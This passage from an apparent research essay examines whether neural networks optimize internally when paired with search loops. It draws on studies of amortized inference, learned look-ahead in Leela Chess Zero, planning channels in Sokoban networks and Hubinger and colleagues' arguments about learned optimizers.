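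The large gain from the loop is even evidence in the network's favour. A network that always solved one problem in a hundred and never solved the others would also score 1% alone, but drawing 300 proposals from it would gain nothing. A loop can reach 95% with 300 draws only if the network has a reasonable chance of proposing the right answer on nearly every problem. If that chance were below 0.23% on more than a tenth of the problems, the loop would fail on more than half of those, and the overall failure rate would be above 5%. So on at least nine problems in ten, the network must be over two million times as likely as a random guess to be right.

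As with AlphaGo Zero, the network's share of the gain depends on the baseline. If the baseline succeeded once in 10,000 tries instead of once in a billion, the network's share would drop from 23 bits to 6.6, about the same as the loop's.

Bits also measure only how much the network contributes. The seven digits count as 23 bits whether the network found them by testing candidates inside its forward pass or memorised them in training. Similarly, a table with 32 rows could replace the network in the bisection example, because five halvings leave only 32 possible intervals to output.

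### Finding the right region

Many problems have many solutions that no small change can improve, and most of these solutions are poor. A loop that improves its answer in small steps will end at one of them, and its starting point determines which one. The network can therefore help mainly by starting the loop in a good region, or *basin*, even if its own answer scores badly.

Yamaguti (2026) studied a problem of this kind in *Amortized Set Prediction for Inverse IFS Reconstruction from Density Maps*. Certain fractals can be drawn by repeatedly applying a few simple maps, each of which shrinks, turns and shifts the picture. Recovering the maps from the picture is much harder. Yamaguti trained a network to output the maps in one forward pass, then refined them with a loop of gradient steps that brought the redrawn picture closer to the original. For comparison, Yamaguti also ran the same loop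 from four random starts and kept the best result.

| | Random starts | Random starts + loop | Network | Network + loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (256 test fractals, 30 steps) | 0.155 | 0.077 | 0.055 | 0.026 |
| Error below one pixel width (101 benchmark fractals, 100 steps) | – | 28% | 0% | 83% |

On the benchmark, the network alone never gets within a pixel, so the loop's gain is the full 83%. But the loop reaches only 28% from random starts, so starting from the network's proposals adds 55 points to its score.

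These results repeat the pattern from the bisection example. In absolute terms, the network and the loop are substitutive, because the loop removes 0.078 of error from the random starts and only 0.029 from the network's output. In relative terms they are almost exactly additive, because the loop divides the error by about 2.0 in one case and 2.1 in the other. By the one-pixel standard they are complementary, but that comparison uses a different set of fractals and a longer loop, so the match with bisection is only approximate.

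On the 256 test fractals, more steps didn't make up for a bad start. After 1,000 steps, 75% of the network's answers were within a pixel, compared with 34% for the random starts. The network's advantage depends on the problems, though. On the benchmark, it fell from 55 points after 100 steps to 8 points after 1,000. On fractals whose maps shrink the picture less than any in training, random starts did about as well as the network after 30 steps.

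Yamaguti also trained a second network with the same encoder and data. The original network learned to reproduce the maps that had generated each picture, while the second learned to make the redrawn picture match, which is also the loop's objective.

| Average error | No loop | 1,000 steps | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to reproduce the maps | 0.0546 | 0.0190 | 65% |
| Trained to match the picture | 0.0340 | 0.0295 | 13% |
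| Best of four random starts | 0.1546 | 0.0276 | 82% |

The loop ends up with a worse result from the picture-matching network's answers than from random starts. By step 1 of the inference, that network would still have made a larger contribution than the network that learned the maps, because it scores better alone and gains less from the loop. Yamaguti added random noise to the answers to check whether they were stuck in shallow dips, and the loop still ended up in equally poor places. Picture-matching had put the answers in a bad region where each was close to the best available. The network that learned the maps gave answers that were worse before the loop ran but lay in a much better region.

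A network could choose a region by comparing several, or by learning which features of a picture usually go with which maps. Yamaguti's measurements don't distinguish between these two methods, because they cover only where the answers are and where the loop moves them.

### The amortization gap

Work on variational autoencoders provides a precise measure of what a loop could add to a network's first answer. These models explain each data point $x$, such as an image, by a short list of hidden numbers $z$. An inference network takes in the image and outputs $q$, an approximate probability distribution over the hidden numbers. The score $\mathcal{L}[q]$ is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, the log-probability of the image under the model, and the two are equal only when $q$ is exactly right.

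Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the shortfall in two:

$$\underbrace{\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q]}_{\text{inference gap}} = \underbrace{\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q^*]}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}[q^*] - \mathcal{L}[q]}_{\text{amortization gap}}$$

Here $q^*$ is the best distribution of the permitted kind for this image. The *approximation gap* exists because the permitted kind may be too simple. A single bell curve, for example, can't match a distribution with two peaks. The *amortization gap* is what the network loses by answering in one pass instead of fitting $q$ to each image separately. One reason for this gap, as *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) explains, is that training for good average performance can leave a network imprecise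 on any single observation.

The amortization gap is the loop gain when the loop runs until it finds the best answer. Cremer and colleagues measured it on simplified colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 data set. The inference gap was 52.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), of which 37.5 were amortization gap and 14.8 approximation gap. On handwritten digits, which are much easier, the amortization gap was 1.3 nats and the approximation gap was 1.4.

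To find $q^*$, they started the optimization from the model's default distribution, not from the network's output. This is reasonable if the optimization finds $q^*$ from any starting point. But in that case, starting from the network's output would only save the loop some steps. With unlimited time, the loop would reach the same final score without the network, no matter how good the network's first answer is or how extensively it searches in its forward pass.

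In practice, loops have limited time, so the starting point matters. Statisticians call combining an inference network with a fixed number of gradient steps *semi-amortised* inference. In *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018) trained the two together by passing the training signal back through the refinement steps to the network. They tested the method on artificial sequences from a known source, for which the best possible score was about 19.63 nats (lower is better).

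| Method | Score (nats) | Distance from the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Network only | 21.77 | 2.14 |
| 20 gradient steps from a random start | 22.33 | 2.70 |
| Network, then 20 gradient steps | 20.13 | 0.50 |

The network alone beats 20 steps from a random start, and the combination is much better than either. The difference of 1.64 nats between the first and last rows isn't strictly a loop gain, because Kim and colleagues trained a separate network for each. They measured a loop gain directly on questions and answers from Yahoo, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model chooses between at each point. Perplexity was 60.4 for their combined system and 62.0 for the same trained network without the refinement steps.

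A more recent example is *ELPAC* (2026), which estimates how far each person in a study has moved through a series of stages. With the rest of the model frozen, 50 gradient steps on each person's own data improved the estimates by about 13% over a single pass.

The size of such a gap does not show how the network reached its first answer. The formula contains only $q$, $q^*$ and the model's probabilities, so two networks that output the same $q$ have the same gap, even if they compute $q$ differently. A large gap can come from a network that does no searching. Cremer and colleagues fitted an inference network with no hidden layers to a fixed model of handwritten digits, and its amortization gap was 43.2 nats. Such a network is a single linear transformation, with almost no room to generate and compare candidates. But an unrolled solver that stopped after a few steps could leave a gap just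 as large. A small gap does not show that a network searches, either. Cremer and colleagues measured these gaps on training images, where a network that had memorised the best answer for each image would have had no gap.

Designers can also shrink the amortization gap without adding any search. *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues, 2026) adds a small second network that adjusts the inference network's weights for each input, still within a single forward pass. On artificial data with a known source, the score rose from −7.83 to −6.36, where higher is better. Because the model and the permitted kind of distribution stayed fixed, the whole improvement came from shrinking that gap. An ordinary inference network needed roughly 116 parameters to do about as well, compared with 68 for the two networks together.

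*Iterative Amortized Inference* (Marino, Yue and Mandt, 2018) instead trains a network to do the refining. The network receives its current estimate and the gradient of the score, outputs a better estimate, and repeats. If all the repetitions count as part of the network, the network optimizes and leaves only a small gap. The computation is the same if only the first estimate counts, but the gap is then larger and the optimizing belongs to the loop.

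## Are there trained networks that do this?

At least two trained networks come close to doing this, though nobody designed them as solvers. Leela Chess Zero's network represents future moves within a single forward pass and uses them to choose its move. On thousands of chess puzzles, it does this and favours the right move in an intermediate layer, but then outputs a different one, so any gain from adding tree search is credited entirely to the search. A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban builds a plan over several passes, and it solves more levels when it gets extra passes before its first move.

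*Look-ahead* means representing future moves and using them to choose the present one. Search also involves comparing several possible lines of play.

### Finding future moves inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela's network with the tree search switched off. The network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares of the board, and every layer updates these lists. Information passes between squares through *attention heads*, which compute a weight for each pair of squares that sets how much information flows from one to the other. At the end, the network scores each move using only the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.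 Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares those moves involve.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues needed positions where simple rules of thumb fail. They started from 900,000 puzzles on the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move, and kept the roughly 22,500 that the full Leela network solved but a smaller, weaker one did not. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook delivers checkmate on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third.

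Their main tool was *activation patching*, which measures how much the output depends on one part of the network's internal state. The experimenter runs the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board. The experimenter then copies the activations of one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run, and lets the original run finish. If the right move becomes much less likely, that square held information the network needed. Jenner and colleagues chose alterations that had a large effect on the full network's choice of move and a small effect on the weaker network's, so that patching would pick out whatever the full network does beyond simple rules.

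They measured the effects in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ for a move with probability $p$. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, lowered the log-odds by 0.55 on average, enough to go from 50% to about 37%. The most influential square was the altered square in early layers, the third move's landing square in middle layers, and the first move's landing square in late layers.

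This order suggests that information travels from the future move to the present one, and one attention head in layer 12 seems to carry much of it. One of the head's 4,096 attention weights controls the flow from the third move's landing square to the first move's. This weight was the largest in 29.8% of puzzles. Setting it to zero lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect.

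Jenner and colleagues also found heads whose weights follow how a particular piece moves, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move was a rook move, they blocked the information that the rook heads carried out of the square where the rook would land. They did the same for knights and bishops. This lowered the log-odds of the best move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference. The network therefore seems to use information about what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

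Finally, they trained a *probe*, a small model that predicts one fact from a network's activations. Theirs had 92% accuracy in predicting where the third move would land. A probe can sometimes learn to work out the answer itself, so they also trained one on a copy of the network with random weights, and it reached only 15%.

These experiments follow one line of play at a time, in puzzles with a single best line. In the post announcing the paper, also called *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner strongly suspects that Leela's network sometimes compares several lines. But Jenner also says that a network could instead examine one promising line and, if that line turned out badly, fall back on a generally safe move.

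### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the output in most types of puzzle. The evidence for the seventh move was weaker, though a probe could still predict it more accurately from the trained network than from a random one.

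The layer-12 head also has a more general role. It responds strongly when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player then strikes elsewhere. Cruz found signs of this response whether the pattern began with the first move of the solution or a later one. The head mattered most in lines that end in checkmate, and another head in the same layer seemed to play a similar role in lines that don't.

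Cruz's other experiment bears more directly on search. It used 609 puzzles in which two first moves, A and B, were about equally good and the network gave each a probability of around one half. Patching the square of the *third* move in B's line often made the network more likely to play A, and patching the corresponding square in A's line often made it more likely to play B. This is partly because the probabilities of all moves add up to one, so anything that weakens B helps A. The result still suggests that each candidate's probability depends on information about where that candidate leads. A network that uses such information for two moves and then prefers one is at least close to internal optimization. Cruz concedes, however, that the experiments can't settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

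### Planning or pattern recognition?

A commenter on Jenner's post made the case for pattern recognition in detail. Suppose the network has learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 is often good when the enemy king is in the corner and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it also learns the exceptions, such as positions where a black bishop can drop back to h6 and block the check. This network would need to know whether the rook can use h4, so patching h4 would damage its output just as it damages Leela's. But it would have no general procedure for following a line and judging the result. It wouldn't find a combination if the training data contained no examples of it.

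Jenner replied that no sharp boundary separates the two. A rule about specific squares can extend to the mirror image of the position, then to any checkmate by a rook, then to any trapped piece, and a general enough rule begins to look like an algorithm. Jenner guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, and argued against narrow rules by noting that the attention heads serve a wide range of positions. Cruz's finding that one head handles the same pattern at different points in a line supports this reply. The commenter answered that patterns built from general parts are still patterns, and that look-ahead should work on combinations the network has never seen.

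The same commenter later tested Leela's network on composed chess problems, which are usually harder to guess than positions from real games. On 1,895 problems with only one winning move, the network chose that move slightly more than half the time. It did better on long checkmates than on short ones, although following a longer line should be harder. Its estimate of White's winning chances was about 40% on the checkmates it solved and about 30% on those it missed, whereas a player who had seen the checkmate would have been nearly certain of winning.

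This is good evidence that the network often picks the right first move without working out the win. It has less bearing on Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, because the commenter didn't remove problems that a weaker network would also get right, and some of those have natural-looking solutions. A network could also look ahead in some positions and guess in others. Replying to another comment on the post, Jenner accepts that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions, and reports that the look-ahead mechanisms seem much less common in random positions than in the selected puzzles.

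Researchers have also tested networks on unfamiliar positions, such as those in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on each player's back rank so that memorised openings are of little use. Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer with 9 million parameters that reached 2,054 Elo at ordinary blitz chess on Lichess but only 1,539 at Chess960. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network thirty times larger. It consistently chose legal moves in positions very different from its training data and found good moves in unusual puzzles, but at Chess960 it was weaker than programs with explicit search.

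Both results give the sceptics some support, although neither network is Leela. A drop in strength also doesn't show which part of a network failed. A network that looks ahead still has to evaluate the positions it reaches, and if it learned to do this from ordinary chess, its evaluations may be poor in Chess960 even when the look-ahead works.

Leela's network represents future moves and depends on these representations in tactical positions, but it is uncertain how general the mechanism is. If the sceptics are right, the network may do no internal optimization. But their case rests on how the network generalises and what its activations could mean, not on how much the tree search adds.

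### Forgotten puzzles

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek compared what the network computes with what the search adds on the same positions. They used the *logit lens*, which shows what the network would play if it stopped at an intermediate layer. It removes the contributions of all later layers and passes the activations straight to the part of the network that outputs moves. Playing strength rises to about 1,000 Elo in the early layers, hardly changes through the middle ones, and then climbs to 1,670 at the second-to-last layer and 2,268 at the output.

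In many puzzles, an intermediate layer had the solution but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. After applying Jenner and colleagues' filters for difficult tactical positions, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the network, given the correct moves so far, to put more than 50% probability on each of the player's later moves in the solution.

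Many of the missed solutions are short. Of the forgotten puzzles, 45.6% end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles. In 68.3%, the network instead plays a quiet move, one that makes no immediate threat by check or capture.

An intermediate layer might have found these moves without any look-ahead. Earlier layers tend to prefer aggressive play, and more than three quarters of the right moves are checks, with a similar share captures. A layer that simply liked checks and captures would sometimes be right by luck. To see whether look-ahead was involved, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles:

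- Patching gave the same pattern as on solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's landing square mattered most in the middle and later layers, and the first move's landing square took over after that.
- Setting the single weight in the layer-12 head to zero again lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.
- Probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

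They also looked at puzzles where patching had revealed look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. When they set that one weight to zero, the right move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of these puzzles. Look-ahead therefore helped produce many of the intermediate answers, though these results don't show that it produced every one.

Much of the forgetting happens in the final layer. Each layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. If the network chose its move right after the last attention step, it would still solve 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, so in those cases the final feed-forward step alone replaces the solution. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They found that late layers give more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the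 opponent's threats, and less to attacking.

They tested this explanation by *steering*, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations during a forward pass. They calculated which direction in the activations made the network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, then steered in the opposite direction just before the final layer. With a strength chosen on a different set of puzzles, this recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, far more than random directions did. The result is strong evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failure. However, on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering solved not only 62.4% of the forgotten ones but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Some of its benefit may therefore come from making the network more likely to sacrifice, which suits puzzles. Steering also gained 519 solutions but lost 129 that the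 network had previously found.

Sandmann and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the training targets favored the safe moves. On the forgotten puzzles, the tree search that Leela's policy learns to imitate gave the right move 93.1% of the visits on average. The network probably never encountered these positions in training, and its usually sound preference for safe moves failed on them.

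### The loop gain on forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues then ran the full engine on both sets of puzzles with different search budgets. They also ran an otherwise identical engine that took its policy from the second-to-last layer. With a budget of one node, the engine plays the policy's top move without searching further. A puzzle counts as solved if the engine plays the first move of the solution.

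| Puzzles | Policy taken from | 1 node | 8 nodes | 128 nodes | 800 nodes | Loop gain at 800 nodes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Final layer | 0.0% | 53.7% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 97.8 |
| Forgotten | Second-to-last layer | 43.7% | 75.3% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 54.9 |
| Solved | Final layer | 100.0% | 99.98% | >99.99% | 100.0% | 0.0 |
| Solved | Second-to-last layer | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.97% | 23.3 |

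On the forgotten puzzles, the search raises the normal engine's score by nearly 98 points, close to the largest gain possible. Yet an intermediate layer of the network had the right move in every one of these puzzles, and look-ahead was working much as it does when the network succeeds. This counts against the inference from loop gain, which implies that the network contributed almost nothing and did little optimizing.

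The modified engine shows that the loop gain depends little on that look-ahead. Both engines run the same first 14 layers and use the same value estimates, so any look-ahead in those layers is identical. The loop gain differs only because of how the last layer changes the policy. Taking the policy one layer earlier cuts the loop gain by 43 points on forgotten puzzles. It raises the gain by 23 points on solved puzzles, because the final layer improves the choice of move there.

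The starting score is 0.0% because Sandmann and colleagues picked puzzles that the network's final output got wrong, so the 97.8 points don't describe Leela's usual loop gain. Their steering figures imply that roughly 450 of the 10,000 puzzles in the general set were forgotten ones, or about 40% of those the network got wrong. When Ruoss and colleagues tested Leela on the same set, search added 11 points to its score. If search solves nearly all forgotten puzzles, as the table suggests, around two fifths of that gain came from puzzles where an earlier layer already had the solution. Some of those earlier answers were probably lucky, since the general set includes puzzles that don't require look-ahead.

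The search also relies on the network's value estimates. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the estimate is higher after the right move than after the move the network chose. A good part of the loop's success therefore comes from running the same network again one or more moves later. The loop gain measures what this repeated use adds to a single pass, and does not separately measure the contribution of the programmed search.

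Forgotten puzzles also do not show that the network searches for moves that score well on an explicit objective, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires. Jenner writes that Leela's network is unlikely to contain a compact representation of winning that could be swapped for another goal. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but ran their causal tests on only one. Their results do establish that a network can compute the solution to a problem but output something else, with nearly all of the measured gain coming from the loop.

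### Sokoban and extra thinking time

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. The networks in the studies below use the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) design, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The standard version has three layers and runs them three times for each move. Each run is a *tick*, and the network carries its internal state from tick to tick and from move to move. It learns by trial and error from rewards, with no built-in simulator of the game and no search program.

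Researchers can give such a network *thinking steps* by showing it the same position several times and ignoring the moves it outputs. This loop only runs the network again. Unlike Leela's tree search, it has no objective and doesn't score or select candidates, so any improvement must come from computation that the network has learned to do.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7%. Beyond 16 steps, the success rate fell slightly. The network solved some levels only with the extra time. Without it, the network pushed the first box in these levels onto a target about four moves too early, which can block the way for the other boxes.

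An improvement like this could have several causes, so they examined the network's internal state. They trained probes to predict, for each square, which way a box there would next move. The probes correctly predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. During thinking steps, the plan that the probes read out became longer and more accurate. When they changed the activations to alter a box's predicted direction, the box went the new way in about half of the cases. When they tried every alternative direction and ignored those that would get the box stuck, they succeeded in 82.5% of cases.

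Early in a level, the network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step slightly reduces its reward. Most of this circling seems to give it extra time to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan improved about 60% faster per step during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the network made the same moves it had made after the circle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

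In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) gave a similar network five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, in each of 1,000 levels and read its plan after every tick. On average, the plan became more accurate over these ticks. In some levels, the network first planned an obvious but impossible route for a box and then replaced it with a longer one that worked. The plans seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, as in the standard method of bidirectional search.

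Bush and colleagues also altered the network's plan on levels they had built with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. Adding the probes' vectors to its final layer made it take the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. In levels where the network had to choose which way to push a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

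They saved a copy of the network after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the plan and how many additional levels the network solved when given five thinking steps. The two measures rose together, and the network began to benefit reliably from extra time only once its internal representation of the plan was well developed. In this case, a larger gain from iterating was a sign of more internal planning, whereas the inference from loop gain would suggest less.

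### How the Sokoban network builds its plan

Probes can show that a plan exists without showing how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how the network makes its plan from its weights. The network's internal state contains 96 grids, called channels, each with one number per square of the maze. The researchers identified 59 of them as *path channels*, which store future movements. In a channel for boxes moving right, for example, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will move right.

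To confirm that these channels hold the plan, they erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps, and the network's solve rate dropped by 57.6%. It dropped by only 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels, but by 41.3% when they erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, so the difference isn't due to the number of channels.

The network builds a plan in stages:

1. It starts short path segments next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
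2. At each tick, learned weights extend the segments, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They extend a path straight ahead more strongly than around a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights carry these back along a path that has run into trouble and erase its last few steps. Another route can then take its place, which is a form of backtracking.
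4. If two paths would send a box in different directions from the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last stage on a level with two equally good routes. Both routes were active at first, and within a few ticks only one was left. When the researchers removed the weights through which the two directions inhibit each other, both routes stayed active. They found the path-extending weights and the competition between paths in four other networks trained from different random starts. They also used their account of the mechanism to help the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 mazes, solve a 40-by-40 one by making its path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong.

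This procedure generates candidate paths, discards those that fail and selects among the rest, so it fits the definition of internal optimization better than anything researchers have shown in Leela's network. In 2024, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues looked for a mechanism that compares plans and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search by generating several plans, evaluating them and picking the one with the highest predicted value. Their definition of search included partial plans, so the competition between paths in the 2025 study is evidence against that conclusion.

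The 2025 study also calls the network a mesa-optimizer and treats the numbers in the path channels as a learned value function. Those numbers differ from the training reward, which falls by 0.1 with each step, because the path channels don't record path length. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route connects a box to a target first and then suppresses the longer one. Part of the network's preference is thus built into how the paths grow, and it is debatable whether this counts as an explicitly represented objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The account is also incomplete, since 21 of the 96 channels have no clear interpretation.

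DRC networks are recurrent and can keep improving their plans from one move to the next, so they don't refute Millidge's doubt about powerful optimizers in a fixed-length pass without recurrence. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence, but the detailed account of the mechanism comes from recurrent networks.

Recurrence also makes it harder to tell how much of a network's planning happens in a single pass. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared Sokoban networks of different depths that ran only once per move. Those without recurrence benefited from more layers, while the recurrent ones performed best with only two to four. At the start of a level, a shallow recurrent network's plan contained fewer of its future moves than a deeper network's plan did, but it caught up within a few moves. Measured on the first pass alone, the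 shallower network would seem to plan less, although it went on to play as well as the deeper one.

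## Does putting a loop around a network make internal optimization less likely?

Putting a loop around a network can make internal optimization less likely, but mainly when training runs the loop and rewards only its final result. AlphaZero's training instead pushes the network to predict the result of its search, which favours networks that look ahead. Two serious arguments still support inferring from a large loop gain that the network is not optimizing internally, one about what training rewards and one about what a single forward pass can compute.

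### The pressure argument

The first argument comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who suggest that a hard-coded search makes learned optimization less useful. They offer this as a hypothesis and don't test it with an experiment.

The idea follows from their account of why learned optimizers would arise at all. Performing well on a varied task takes a certain amount of optimization, which they measure in bits, one for each halving of the options. Training can supply those bits by tuning rules of thumb, or the trained network can supply them by searching when it meets a problem. Suppose that the task has $N$ situations that each need a different policy, that training can spend $P$ bits, and that producing a network capable of $x$ bits of search costs $f(x)$ of them. Training has to spread the remaining bits over all $N$ situations, while the network can apply its whole search to the situation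 it is in. Each situation therefore gets

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x$$

As the number of situations $N$ grows, tuning achieves less for each one and search becomes more attractive. Chess has an enormous number of positions, and Hubinger and colleagues think that a network trained to play it well without a tree search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search itself.

This formula doesn't include the loop, and adding it exposes a gap in the argument. If a loop adds $L$ bits in every situation, the total rises by $L$ whatever the value of $x$, so the best $x$ stays the same. The loop makes internal search less useful only if the network's bits lose value once the loop has added its own. That could happen if the loop alone reaches a good enough score, or if the loop and the network would find the same things. In terms of the four-cell comparison, the pressure argument needs internal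 search and the loop to be substitutive. If they are complementary, adding the loop makes internal search more useful.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that a penalty on computing time would favour precomputed rules over search inside the network. A loop creates such a penalty because it runs the network so often. AlphaZero, for example, searched about 80,000 chess positions per second (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). When the time for each move is fixed, a slower network evaluates fewer positions, so designers have a reason to keep the forward pass short.

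### The architecture argument

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge doubts only that powerful optimizers exist inside a single fixed-length pass. Millidge mentions that language models can learn to solve linear regression problems given in their input, possibly by running something like gradient descent across their layers. An optimizer could also form across several passes, as when a language model writes text that its later passes read.

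The commenter who replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs also pointed out that language models are good at imitating people who plan and optimize, and took this as evidence that something close to search happens inside a forward pass. Another commenter answered that heuristics learned from an enormous amount of training could produce the same behaviour.

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many planning steps a language model can take in one pass. Their puzzle is a star-shaped graph with several equally long branches leading out from a centre. The model is given the graph's connections and the node at the end of one branch, and has to name the first node on that branch. The branches look alike near the centre, so the model can beat guessing only by tracing the connections. Xu and colleagues trained each model on branches of a single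 length and scored only its final answer.

A small transformer with eight layers learned to take up to three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4, which could be tested only by putting examples in its prompt, reached seven. Once models could write out their steps, they learned to handle twenty steps after only 20 training updates.

The architecture probably doesn't set the limit, although these low numbers seem to support Millidge. Models trained on five-step problems could solve some eight-step ones, while models trained directly on eight-step problems learned nothing. Xu and colleagues also point to earlier work in which small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long problems carried out at least 15 steps almost perfectly. The main difficulty seems to be discovering the method when training gives no credit for partial progress. Hubinger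 and colleagues call this *reachability*. Training that works by small improvements finds an algorithm only if a path of roughly increasing scores leads to it.

The puzzle tests long chains of computation more than search. Attention patterns in the small transformer suggest that it works backwards from the target, which doesn't require comparing candidates. The architecture argument applies equally to a network without a loop, so a large gain from the loop doesn't strengthen the argument.

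### How AlphaZero's network learns from its search

In AlphaZero's training, the loop gives the network something to imitate. Silver and colleagues describe a cycle that starts from random weights:

1. The program plays against itself. At each position it runs a tree search guided by the current network and records $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the share of visits that each move received.
2. It chooses a move using $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and plays on to the end of the game, where it records the result $z$ as a win (+1), a draw (0) or a loss (−1).
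3. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss
$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$
4. The updated network guides the search in later games.

The first term penalises the gap between the value estimate $v$ and the result, the second penalises the gap between the policy $\mathbf{p}$ and the search's visit shares, and the third penalises large weights.

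Suppose the policy gives 60% to a move that wins a pawn, 20% to a safer move and 20% to a third. The search finds a dangerous reply to the first move and divides its visits 10%, 80% and 10% among the three moves. The second term of the loss is then 1.50. If the policy had matched the visit shares exactly, the term would have been 0.64, its lowest possible value. Gradient descent therefore favours any change that helps the network allow for the dangerous reply in one pass. Once the policy matches those visit shares, the next search starts from better proposals and usually produces a better target.

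The value estimate also has to account for future search, because it predicts the result of a game in which both players keep searching. A position with a hidden winning combination therefore counts as good if later searches will find the combination.

Training compares the network's own policy with the search's answer, so the network is still penalised for missing a dangerous reply that the search finds. This is nearly the opposite of what the pressure argument assumes. But the loss depends only on outputs, so a network that recognises a familiar danger gets the same score as one that works out the reply, if their policies agree. Leela's network was also trained on search targets, and its look-ahead suggests that such training can produce at least some working-out.

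### When the loop runs, and what gets the credit

A loop added only after training can't have influenced what the network learned. Best-of-N sampling is often added this way. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that standard fine-tuning teaches a language model to give the best single response, even if its users will later sample many and pick one. Picking a response doesn't change the weights, so the pressure argument doesn't apply, however much the loop improves the results.

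A loop can also run only during training. The method in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) searches for answers that pass a check, trains the model on them, and deploys the model without the search. This training pushes the model to produce in one attempt answers that previously took many attempts.

When the loop runs in both training and use, the effect depends on what earns credit. AlphaZero's network has to match the search. Other methods give credit for the final result of the loop, and here the pressure argument has real force. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, analysed training that counts a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the loop succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. Compared with training on single attempts, this multiplies the push to improve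 on each problem by

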